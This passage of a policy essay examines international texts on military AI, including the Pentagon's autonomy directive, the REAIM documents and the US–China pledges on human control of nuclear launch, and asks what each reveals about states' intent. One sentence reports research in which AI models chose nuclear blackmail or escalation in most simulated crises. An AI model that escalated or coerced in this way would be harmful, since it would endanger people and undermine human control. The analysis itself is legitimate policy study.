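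The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment may come before the weapon fires, when a commander decides where to switch it on and for how long. The directive cannot mean that a person must approve every shot, because it also sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that choose their own targets. For instance, the captain of a ship under missile attack might let its defences fire by themselves for ten minutes because no sailor could approve each shot in time. The word "appropriate" allows for this, but it would also allow for much that a rival might find more alarming.

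The main check is the review procedure in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that, with some exceptions, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The Pentagon updated the directive on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department presented the declaration. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) says that the core was unchanged. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. A Pentagon official told the outlet that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

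A larger revision of Directive 3000.09 may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would happen to the safeguards. He noted that the existing directive requires officials to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area, can be stopped and resist tampering. Gallego (2026) feared that a rushed version would shorten testing or limit human judgment. He also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to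 cause one by tampering with a hastily fielded weapon.

In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The revision was due on 3 September, but there seems to have been no announcement that it is finished. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a less detailed House version that leaves more to the Pentagon, and reports that it is uncertain whether the new rules will become law.

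The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the Political Declaration, and it would hardly need to, since a non-binding text can fall out of use without any announcement. The declaration's meaning in Washington now depends largely on the directive, whose senior reviews Steene and Jenks cite as an example of clause C in practice. If the Pentagon cut those reviews, the United States could remain an endorser while doing less to follow the declaration. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, under a targeting doctrine approved in April, AI is expected to initiate actions while humans monitor it, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

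### What the three REAIM texts add

The REAIM summits bring together governments, companies, academics and campaigners, and their documents are also non-binding. The Call to Action issued at The Hague (REAIM, 2023) sets out 25 points. The participants committed to work towards keeping humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI, and invited states to write national strategies. They also recognised that adopting AI too slowly "may result in a military disadvantage" and that adopting it too early may cause accidental harm. Little, if anything, in the document would require a signatory to stop any activity.

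The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), from the Seoul summit of September 2024, goes a little further. It names the uses of AI that deserve most attention, including weapons, cyber operations and systems that help commanders decide, but sets no limit on any of them. It also states that work on responsible AI should not hamper research, development or experimentation. But it does contain, in almost the same words, the nuclear sentence that was removed from the Political Declaration ten months earlier. Only a state with nuclear weapons gives anything up by accepting that sentence. France, Britain and the United States had already accepted it in their 2022 paper, but Pakistan, which had no part in that paper, also endorsed the Blueprint.

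Delegates at A Coruña dropped the nuclear sentence again in February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares the outcome with the advice of the summits' expert commission. The delegates took up two of the commission's five core recommendations. They left out a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, a permanent forum for talks, and a central network of experts. RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear states do not want conditions on their arsenals. This may well explain why those states rejected a binding agreement, but not why the summit dropped a non-binding sentence that several of them had accepted in Seoul.

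In other respects the A Coruña document, Pathways to Action, is the most practical of the three. Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, records that investigators can follow after an incident, and operator training before a system is used in operations. It also says that AI that advises commanders should support human judgment and not replace it, though the appropriate degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances. These measures would give a government a fair amount of administrative work, but they would not restrict which weapons it could build.

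One paragraph would help a worried rival more directly. It encourages states to share information about their policies, consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis and explore visits to one another's facilities. A visiting officer might at least learn whether a test range exists and whether anyone uses it. But the measures are voluntary, and visits should take place only "where feasible and consistent with national security", so the host decides what the visitor sees.

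### Who signed

Support for these texts rose until 2024 and then fell sharply.

| Text | Date of count | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 32 | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration | Later in November 2023 | 47 | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration | March 2024 | 54 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
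| Pathways to Action | 5 February 2026 | 35 | No | No |
| Pathways to Action | 26 February 2026 | 40 | No | No |
| Pathways to Action | Later list | 45 | No | No |

Reports differ on how many countries signed at The Hague. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, as did a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. RSIS gives more than 50. The American Society of International Law's note gives 57, which is probably right because the note is the most careful source and the only one with an exact figure. Hoekstra may have been rounding up. Courthouse News reported that another twenty countries had attended but not signed by the end of the conference.

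The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend. India, Israel, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse the Call to Action. China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were not on the first list of states endorsing the Political Declaration. Israel and Ukraine were American partners fighting wars at the time, so a state's absence from the list does not necessarily mean that it opposes the United States.

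*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) lists 61 endorsers among the more than 90 states represented in Seoul. China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial discussion but declined to support the Blueprint, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (Daum, 2024). At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at first. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45, still well short of Seoul's total.

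### The refusals of 2026

Delegates at A Coruña gave several reasons for the poor result, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS connects this with fears in the preceding weeks that Washington might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

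The Netherlands signed Pathways to Action. Its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing limits whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted them. The comparison fits real restrictions better than it fits Pathways to Action, which would not have stopped anyone from keeping up with a rival.

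Hostile intent looks like a poor general explanation for absence from Spain's list, which includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The missing members are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states fear a Russian attack and rely heavily on American protection, so they had reason to avoid both a text that Washington had refused and anything that might slow their rearmament. Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026) names five foreign defence ministers who held talks with their Spanish counterpart during the summit, from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, Mauritania and North Macedonia. Of these countries, only Kenya is on the list, though nobody suspects the other four of planning to use AI in wars of conquest.

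A rival most wants to know about the United States and China. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, attributed the American refusal to sign to a wish to protect a technological lead and to write the rules with allies alone. He also thought that Washington wanted to remain vague about autonomous weapons. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises his argument in English. But Jin wrote as though the United States had rejected binding rules. The declaration contained none, so the United States could have signed it and kept its lead.

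A change of government explains the American record more simply than a change in American aims towards China. Under Biden, the United States wrote one declaration and endorsed two REAIM documents. Under Trump, it refused to endorse the third and, four months later, reversed several of Biden's requirements for overseeing military AI. A Chinese official might still worry, because a government could want fewer restrictions on its own forces for either defence or attack.

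China's refusal differs because the same leader was in power throughout. Jin attributed it to the vagueness of terms such as "responsible use", the risk of entrenching Western dominance, and China's need for room to develop its own systems while it catches up. The last reason would trouble an American planner most, but a benign state that feared falling behind would also give it. China had also said since The Hague that it preferred to work through the United Nations.

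At A Coruña, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, called on all countries to ensure that weapons "always remain under human control", according to Geopolitechs' translation of the foreign ministry's summary. He also said China would build more AI into its forces but would not enter an arms race. His phrase about human control is stronger than anything in the document he declined to sign, so the refusal is little evidence that China wanted to avoid saying such things. China may have wanted to say them in its own words. Similarly, in 2024, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear use two months after China had turned down the Blueprint. Their Lima statement was narrower, however, and Beijing may have objected to the Blueprint's reference to actions that merely inform a nuclear decision.

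Jin also thought that each power feared the other would cheat, because any rule on military AI would be extremely difficult to verify, and that both saw little value in a text made up mostly of principles. If so, their refusals reveal little about their aims. Refusal was also too common to be much evidence against any one country, since 50 of 85 declined the text on the day. The reversals are somewhat more informative, because each government had earlier supported a similar text. A rival would be right to ask what had changed, but the American election and China's dislike of texts written by others are more obvious explanations than a new plan for war.

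### Critics and defenders

Campaigners for a treaty object that the texts make military AI respectable without limiting it. An official of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the Political Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called it a positive signal but an inadequate response to autonomous weapons. Many governments agree that more is needed. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war.

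The charge that the texts license military AI has some support in their wording, particularly the Call to Action's warning against slow adoption and the Blueprint's protection for research. Signatories' statements also lend it some support. In a speech for the opening day at A Coruña, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of defence staff, described AI as "an operational and strategic necessity" and spoke of maintaining superiority over the adversary, but he also called human control a non-negotiable requirement. These positions are consistent because nothing Spain had signed required it to give up superiority.

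The Chinese complaint that such texts protect an American lead is less convincing. They bind nobody, so they cannot slow China down, and Pathways to Action calls for technical cooperation with countries that are behind. China has a better case about authorship, because endorsing the Political Declaration would mean endorsing a version of Pentagon policy. It might reasonably prefer the United Nations, where it has more say. RSIS points out that states need not choose between forums, since the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, nevertheless thought REAIM had reached "an inflection point", and UNIDIR (2026) reports that he wanted future efforts to take account of the growing work at the UN.

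American officials defend the declaration as a way to prevent accidents. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Hague summit that the United States favoured "responsible speed", meaning it would pursue the benefits of AI while taking care over safety and the laws of war. Her colleague Mallory Stewart argued that AI could give commanders a clearer picture and help them avoid unintended engagements. They could also point to the limited results of the alternative, the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. It works by consensus, and by 2023 it had agreed on neither a treaty nor a definition of "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

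The argument about accidents is strong. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones, and one navy's software mistakes a fishing boat for an attacking vessel. Better testing would make that mistake less likely, and a reliable way to stop the drone would limit the damage. The other navy benefits from both, whether or not its rival is benign, but it needs to know that the rival has done the testing.

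The documents give it no way to find that out, and signatories may not have done much. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued four months after the Seoul summit that the Blueprint would achieve little unless governments committed resources to it.

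## The promise of human control over nuclear launch

American officials cut the sentence on human control over nuclear decisions from the Political Declaration in 2023, and delegates cut it from the REAIM text at A Coruña. A shorter version is the only specific limit on military AI that the United States and China have both put in writing. How much a state gives up by making this promise depends on how much of the work leading to a launch the promise reserves for people.

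### The chain from sensor to missile

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures a government uses to receive warning of a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send orders. In the United States, satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals are real and estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land. If the threat looks serious, they bring the president into a call, where a commander describes a few prepared attack plans. The president can choose one or none. If he chooses one, he proves his identity with a code, and a coded order goes to the crews who fire the weapons. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and detection, assessment and the briefing use up much of that time, so the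 president might have only a few minutes to choose.

AI could do some of the work at every stage of a nuclear launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon policy document, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. At Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, affirming only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

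| Stage | What AI might do | US pledge of 2022 | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Tell a rocket's heat from sunlight on a cloud | Covers critical actions | Does not apply |
| Warning | Choose which signals deserve an alert | Covers critical actions | Does not apply |
| Assessment | Combine radar, satellite and intelligence reports into one estimate | Covers critical actions | Does not apply |
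| Options | Rank attack plans by their likely results | Covers critical actions | Does not apply |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Applies | Applies |
| Order | Check and route the coded message | Covers critical actions | Does not apply |
| Delivery | Steer a weapon around defences | Covers critical actions | Does not apply |

Suppose software reports 87 incoming warheads and a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm, recommends the third plan on a list and sets a five-minute deadline for the president's answer. If he says yes, a human has made the decision, and his country has kept the promise it made in Lima. The 2022 pledge is stricter because it would also require a person to take part in the critical steps that produced the figures. But that person may be an officer who watches a screen and has never overruled the software.

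The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that limit is deliberate, at least on the American side. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and was at the White House in 2021, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people often misstate the idea as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, which he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and detection, and would keep it out only of the decision to use the weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the Lima principle an important point of agreement between the two countries. But she also sees signs that both are integrating AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. If Chinese officers noticed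 new American AI in early warning systems, they could not accuse Washington of breaking its promise.

### What Perimeter automated

The best-known example of partial automation is Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers usually call the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union built it because its leaders feared that American missiles might kill them before they could order a response, which would leave thousands of Soviet warheads unused.

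The journalist David Hoffman has described how the system worked, drawing on the recollections of a Soviet officer familiar with it. In a crisis, the leadership would switch it on. Sensors would monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, while the system checked its links to the General Staff. If it detected explosions and the links were down, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

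Perimeter therefore automated sensing, assessment and much of the transmission of orders. People acted at two points, when the leaders switched the system on and when the officers in the bunker fired the rockets. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered but rejected a version without the officers.

A government could probably rebuild Perimeter today, with modern AI reading the sensors, and still claim to honour the Lima statement, because people would make the decision in advance and confirm it in the bunker. Only the version that Soviet planners rejected would clearly break the promise, so the statement forbids something that even the Soviet Union did not want in the early 1980s, when it was badly frightened of a surprise attack. The 2022 pledge might rule out a little more, because three officers who know only what the sensors report are hardly informing anyone, though they are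 arguably still in the loop.

### How the sentence reached Lima

The idea came from the National Security Commission on AI, an American panel led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2021 it recommended restricting the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls that when he suggested the government adopt such a rule, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would do otherwise. He thinks the sentence got into the posture review almost because they had more pressing things to argue about. Officials who usually defend their weapons and budgets did not oppose the pledge, since it interfered with none of their plans.

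The sentence appears in a paragraph about unintended escalation, which supports reading it as a measure against accidents. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior official for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that none of the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT had made such a statement before, and that Britain and France adopted versions later that year. But the three allies submitted their joint paper in July 2022, before the Pentagon published the review in October. Vaddi may have been referring to the classified review, which went to Congress that spring. The joint paper has essentially the same scope as the American sentence. It uses human "control and involvement" instead of a human "in the loop", and it also covers the actions that inform and execute a decision.

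Persuading China took Washington longer, about two years according to Vaddi, at a time when the two governments barely discussed nuclear weapons. American and Chinese delegations met in November 2023 for what Beijing called consultations on arms control, and the Americans asked for more openness about China's growing arsenal. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recounts that the talks reportedly achieved little and that China later suspended them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The first formal US–China talks on AI followed in Geneva in May 2024, but as far as outsiders could tell, they did not cover nuclear decisions.

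That November, Xi accepted what Vaddi called "a much simpler, less expansive statement". It dropped the references to informing and executing a decision, which removed six of the seven stages in the table. Vaddi counted it as a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. He thought it showed that the two countries shared the same intent. They do both intend to keep a person in charge of launch, but that is separate from what either country intends to do to the other.

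The following month, Biden signed the US defence authorization act for 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how weapons function, how crews check that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. It therefore covers the order and delivery stages, which the Lima statement does not. It is also harder to drop than a sentence in a summit summary, because a president cannot repeal a statute by himself. But it is a statement of policy, not a ban, and it leaves warning and assessment largely open to AI. Beijing could infer from it that Congress shared the president's view, which is useful to know because the presidency changes hands so often.

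Non-nuclear states wanted more, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes it as a call for exclusive human control over the command systems themselves and a ban on AI starting a strike by itself, though Assembly resolutions can only recommend. The article reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to vague language that might restrict military development. Pravda.Ru, a Russian outlet, is a weak source, and its article does not separate votes against from abstentions, which would be much milder dissent.

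France, Britain and the United States had all promised human control three years earlier, and China had affirmed it in Lima. A resolution on whole command systems would also cover the sensors and planning software, where McGuire thinks AI belongs. If the report is right, the nuclear states may have objected because the text would have constrained them, which would suggest that the versions they did accept constrained them very little. They may equally have disliked the idea of non-nuclear states writing rules for their arsenals. The five NPT nuclear powers discuss AI risks among themselves in closed consultations, according to Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association.

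### November 2026

For about a week, it looked as though Russia might join. Shortly before the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese, Russian and American officials had been negotiating for weeks over a possible joint commitment on AI in nuclear arsenals. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* cites one of the newspaper's sources, who said the teams were concentrating on matters where they could agree, in particular the role of AI in nuclear command and control. The source added that China saw progress on nuclear questions as a way to steady its broader relations with the United States. But Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that summarised the same report, wrote that Moscow was cautious about formal restrictions on nuclear command because they could limit its freedom of action.

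Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration, reproduced in Global Times' *Full text* (2026). They committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and warned international courts not to abuse their jurisdiction over state officials. On nuclear weapons, they repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. AI does not appear in the text.

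Nobody has explained publicly why the commitment on AI was dropped. Russian caution is an obvious possible reason, especially since the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. But a sentence like the one from Lima would not have affected Perimeter, so Moscow may have been resisting something broader, or the three governments may have run out of time. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reported that Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals, and added that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Since he said this about a text he had just signed, adding a sentence on AI would probably not have reassured anyone.

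The wider US–China understanding emerged the next day in remarks by two Americans. Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He used the future tense and gave no details. Bessent, on CNBC, said the two presidents had already reached an agreement, which he described in three ways. According to The Straits Times, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

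These three versions differ considerably in scope. A rule that a person must be involved in any military decision AI makes would prevent a ship's defences from shooting down a missile by themselves. A rule limited to major actions would allow that, and perhaps also allow a swarm of drones to clear a single trench on its own. All three versions are broader than the Lima statement, because they cover other military action as well as nuclear strikes, which are major operations on any reading. But they are also looser, because the Lima statement called for human control and Bessent spoke of involvement, which could mean only that a duty officer receives a copy of the order.

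Beijing's account does not confirm any of them. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote the report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, for Xinhua, and China's internet regulator republished it. In it, Xi says that the two countries should improve communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. He does not mention armed forces, operations or weapons. According to the report, both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", but AI is not listed among the agreed points. Trump expressed a wish to cooperate on super intelligence, which he mentioned alongside farm goods and energy.

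Xi's phrase was not new either. At the White House in September, he had spoken of a responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control", as Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development under* reported. Xi may have agreed to more in the room than Xinhua published, or he may have repeated his usual line and Bessent heard it as an answer to an American proposal about military operations. China does not appear to have contradicted Bessent, but it would have had little reason to correct what he said on television if it wanted to keep the summit friendly.

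When the two governments agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, both announced it, and CBS News could compare their statements. Readers could see that Washington and Beijing thought they had agreed to the same thing. Nobody outside the Shenzhen meeting can make that comparison for the understanding on military operations.

Unwritten understandings can still have value. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, and insisted that there be no written deal. The missiles left the following April. China has also notified the United States before missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, although it has rejected calls to sign a new agreement on such notices, as the European Council on Foreign Relations points out. In both cases the other side could observe an act that matched the words.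 The Shenzhen understanding offers nothing similar to observe. If a Chinese general orders an operation after reading a machine's advice, the Americans will see the operation but will have to guess what part the advice played.

Writing a promise down also helps the government that makes it. A colonel drafting requirements for a new command system can look up section 1638. He could learn of the Shenzhen understanding only from a television interview, and would have to choose among Bessent's three versions. The understanding could also change whenever Trump's opinion does. In September, on the day of his talks with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Two months later he announced joint guardrails. An official in Beijing could welcome the change but hesitate to plan around it.

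The Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence than the Lima statement that China's aims are peaceful, because China has not publicly made the promise. Trump usually opposes limits on AI but was willing to have his treasury secretary describe one, so Beijing might reasonably become slightly more confident that his aims are peaceful.

### What a hostile state would give up

The Lima statement is stronger, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, identified its main weakness that day when he told reporters that neither country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. A state gives up nothing by promising not to do something it doesn't want to do, and its rival learns only that it doesn't want to do it.

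A hostile state has at least as much reason as a benign one to keep the launch decision in human hands. A leader who plans to seize territory behind a nuclear threat needs to choose exactly when to raise the threat and when to drop it. If he also fears a coup, he will not want to give launch authority to a machine, which he cannot dismiss or arrest. Nearly every nuclear government, hostile or benign, would therefore make the promise, so it provides almost no evidence of a government's aims.

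A state is most tempted to automate nuclear launch when it fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. This fear was the Soviet motive for Perimeter, and ChinaTalk's introduction to its conversation with Vaddi and McGuire says it will explain why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Such a state may be benign, because it wants to be able to retaliate. A state that intends to strike first, at a time it chooses, has less use for a machine that fires after its leaders are dead. So to the extent that the pledge constrains states, it constrains frightened ones more than aggressive ones. If Russia did block a commitment in Shenzhen, that would be better evidence that it fears losing its leaders than that it is planning a war.

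China arguably gave up more than the United States at Lima for the same reason. Its declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so it has to plan on retaliating after an attack. According to Asia Financial, the US Defense Department estimated in 2023 that China had about 500 operational warheads, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States. A country with a smaller arsenal and a policy of waiting might have particular reason to want a dead hand. But China still gave up little, since it could build something like Perimeter and keep officers in the bunker.

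Vaddi and McGuire reasonably reply that China had not said this before. McGuire stressed how rarely China is willing to say anything on nuclear policy, so even an easy statement was unusual. Chinese officials had long maintained that the United States and Russia, with their far larger arsenals, should act first, and had avoided joint nuclear language that might lead to demands for numbers and inspections. Xi accepted a small risk of such demands by agreeing to the statement.

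However, the risk Xi took was that China might have to talk more about its arsenal, which a hostile China and a benign one would dislike about equally. The sentence on human control is therefore better evidence that he wanted calmer relations with Washington than that his intent was benign. He agreed to it in the last weeks of Biden's term, when he was also telling Biden that he was ready to work with Trump. He might have wanted calm for its own sake, or to gain time while his forces grew. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

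Defenders can also argue that the statement creates a standard. If China were to field a launch system that operates without people, the United States could cite Xi's own words, and other governments would find the charge easier to accept than a complaint based on an American rule. This benefit may grow. When McGuire first proposed the American pledge, in 2021, officials found the idea of a machine making the decision odd. Five years later he described it as a danger that people think about every day. By the 2030s, software may read a warning screen better than any general, and some staff officer will propose letting it respond. It is easier to promise not to do this before anyone wants to.

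A promise that requires no sacrifice today may therefore require one later. Under a signalling model, that sacrifice would make the promise informative, because a rival could learn something from seeing a state keep it despite the disadvantage. But compliance is hard to observe. Vaddi said that how each country integrates AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". An American president could hardly hold Xi to a standard for what happens inside a bunker that no American has seen. The standard would be most useful after a defector, a leak or an accident had made a breach public.

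Officials in Washington worry that Xi will decide to take Taiwan and use China's nuclear arsenal to keep the United States out. He could do this without breaking the Lima promise, because he would be making the decision himself. Few of these officials worry much that China will delegate its arsenal to a computer, which is the danger the promise addresses.

### When the machine shapes what the human sees

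A person who controls the launch decision can still make it on false information. In November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles and ended the alert. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high cloud for five American launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing and partly because he doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles.

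In both cases humans prevented a disaster, which is the strongest argument for the pledge. But the officers in 1979 succeeded because they could check their screens against separate sources, and Petrov could compare one kind of sensor with another. AI is attractive at the assessment stage because it combines such sources into one picture, but that could leave people without the separate sources that Petrov and the officers relied on.

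Suppose, with invented figures, that a satellite network and a radar network each give a false alarm once in 1,000 nights, for unrelated reasons. Both will give a false alarm on the same night about once in a million nights. If a real attack is also a one-in-a-million event each night, and both networks would detect it, an officer who sees both alarms should put the chance of an attack at about 50 per cent. Now suppose that a single AI model processes both feeds and cuts each network's false alarms to one in 10,000 nights, but the same fault in the model sets off both. Double false alarms are now a hundred times more common than before, and when both networks raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 per cent.

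An officer who knows how the software works could allow for this, but one who believes he has two independent confirmations will be far too confident and will have only minutes to discover his mistake. This can happen even when he has full control of the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council made a similar point about war in general, telling VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must keep, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. The same danger arises if AI helps draw up the options given to a president. According to Pravda.Ru, research at King's College London found that advanced AI models turned to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Such simulations are a poor guide to how a purpose-built military system would behave, and no government is known to take its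 nuclear options from a chatbot. Still, a president with five minutes to choose from a list of options is unlikely to choose one that is not on it.

McGuire's case for AI in early warning still has merit. A better model might have recognised sunlight on cloud for what it was and spared Petrov a false alarm. Jordan Schneider, who hosted the ChinaTalk conversation, doubted that AI matters much once missiles are flying and a president has minutes to respond, since by then the situation is already terrible. He thought it might do most good earlier, by making mistakes in peacetime less likely. Whether AI helps or harms depends on choices such as whether to keep the radar feed outside the model, so that officers can still check one source against another. The American pledge of 2022 touches on those choices through the word "informing", but the Lima statement does not mention them.

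Beijing could be sure that an American president would make the launch decision himself and had no wish to attack China, and still have to consider whether his software might mislead him about an incoming attack. A benign state can launch in error as easily as a hostile one, and more easily if it relies on software for everything except the final decision. The American and Chinese security experts whose proposals The Straits Times reported considered a related case, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves the other government minutes to decide whether it is under attack.

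## Why restraint says less when the capability stays in civilian use

A promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch covers a decision that no company makes. Most other military uses of AI are similar to civilian uses, so a government can keep a promise about them while its companies continue to improve the technology behind them.

Suppose an island lies close to a larger country that owns sixty car ferries and has promised never to land troops from them. For ten years the ferries carry only holidaymakers, and the islanders' spies find no breach. The islanders may still be afraid, because every summer they can count how many vehicles the ferries move across the water in a day. If the larger country's army could load tanks onto the ferries tomorrow, ten years of restraint do little to reassure the islanders about next year. If the crews would first need two years of practice and stronger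 ramps, the islanders have less to fear, and they would probably notice the practice.

### Jervis's four cases

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked when states that only want to keep what they have can avoid frightening each other. He distinguished four cases, based on whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it and whether a force built for attack looks different from one built for defence.

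| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending forces look alike | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | Arming still worries the neighbours, but all of them can be fairly safe at once |
| They look different | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may pay | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking forces, and aggressors give themselves away |

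A visible difference between offensive and defensive weapons lets peaceful states recognise one another by what they buy. It also gives warning, since an aggressor has to build an attacking force before using it. Jervis noted that the warning depends on the state being unable to disguise its purchases and needing a fair amount of time to make them. He thought this was almost always true, and for tanks and missiles it was. With AI, a state might be able to turn a civilian capability to military use quietly and quickly.

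It is hard to say whether military AI favours offence or defence. A program that finds flaws in a power grid's software helps an intruder break in and the owner make repairs. Jervis had similar trouble with the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Early studies concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later ones cast doubt on this. He declined to give a firm judgment.

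What governments believe about their weapons may matter more than the truth. Jervis thought Europe could have been in the doubly stable case in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their own weapons. They believed that attack had a large advantage, and once war seemed likely they raced to mobilise. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. If American and Chinese generals come to believe, even wrongly, that AI gives an advantage to whoever moves first, they will behave as though they were in the doubly dangerous case.

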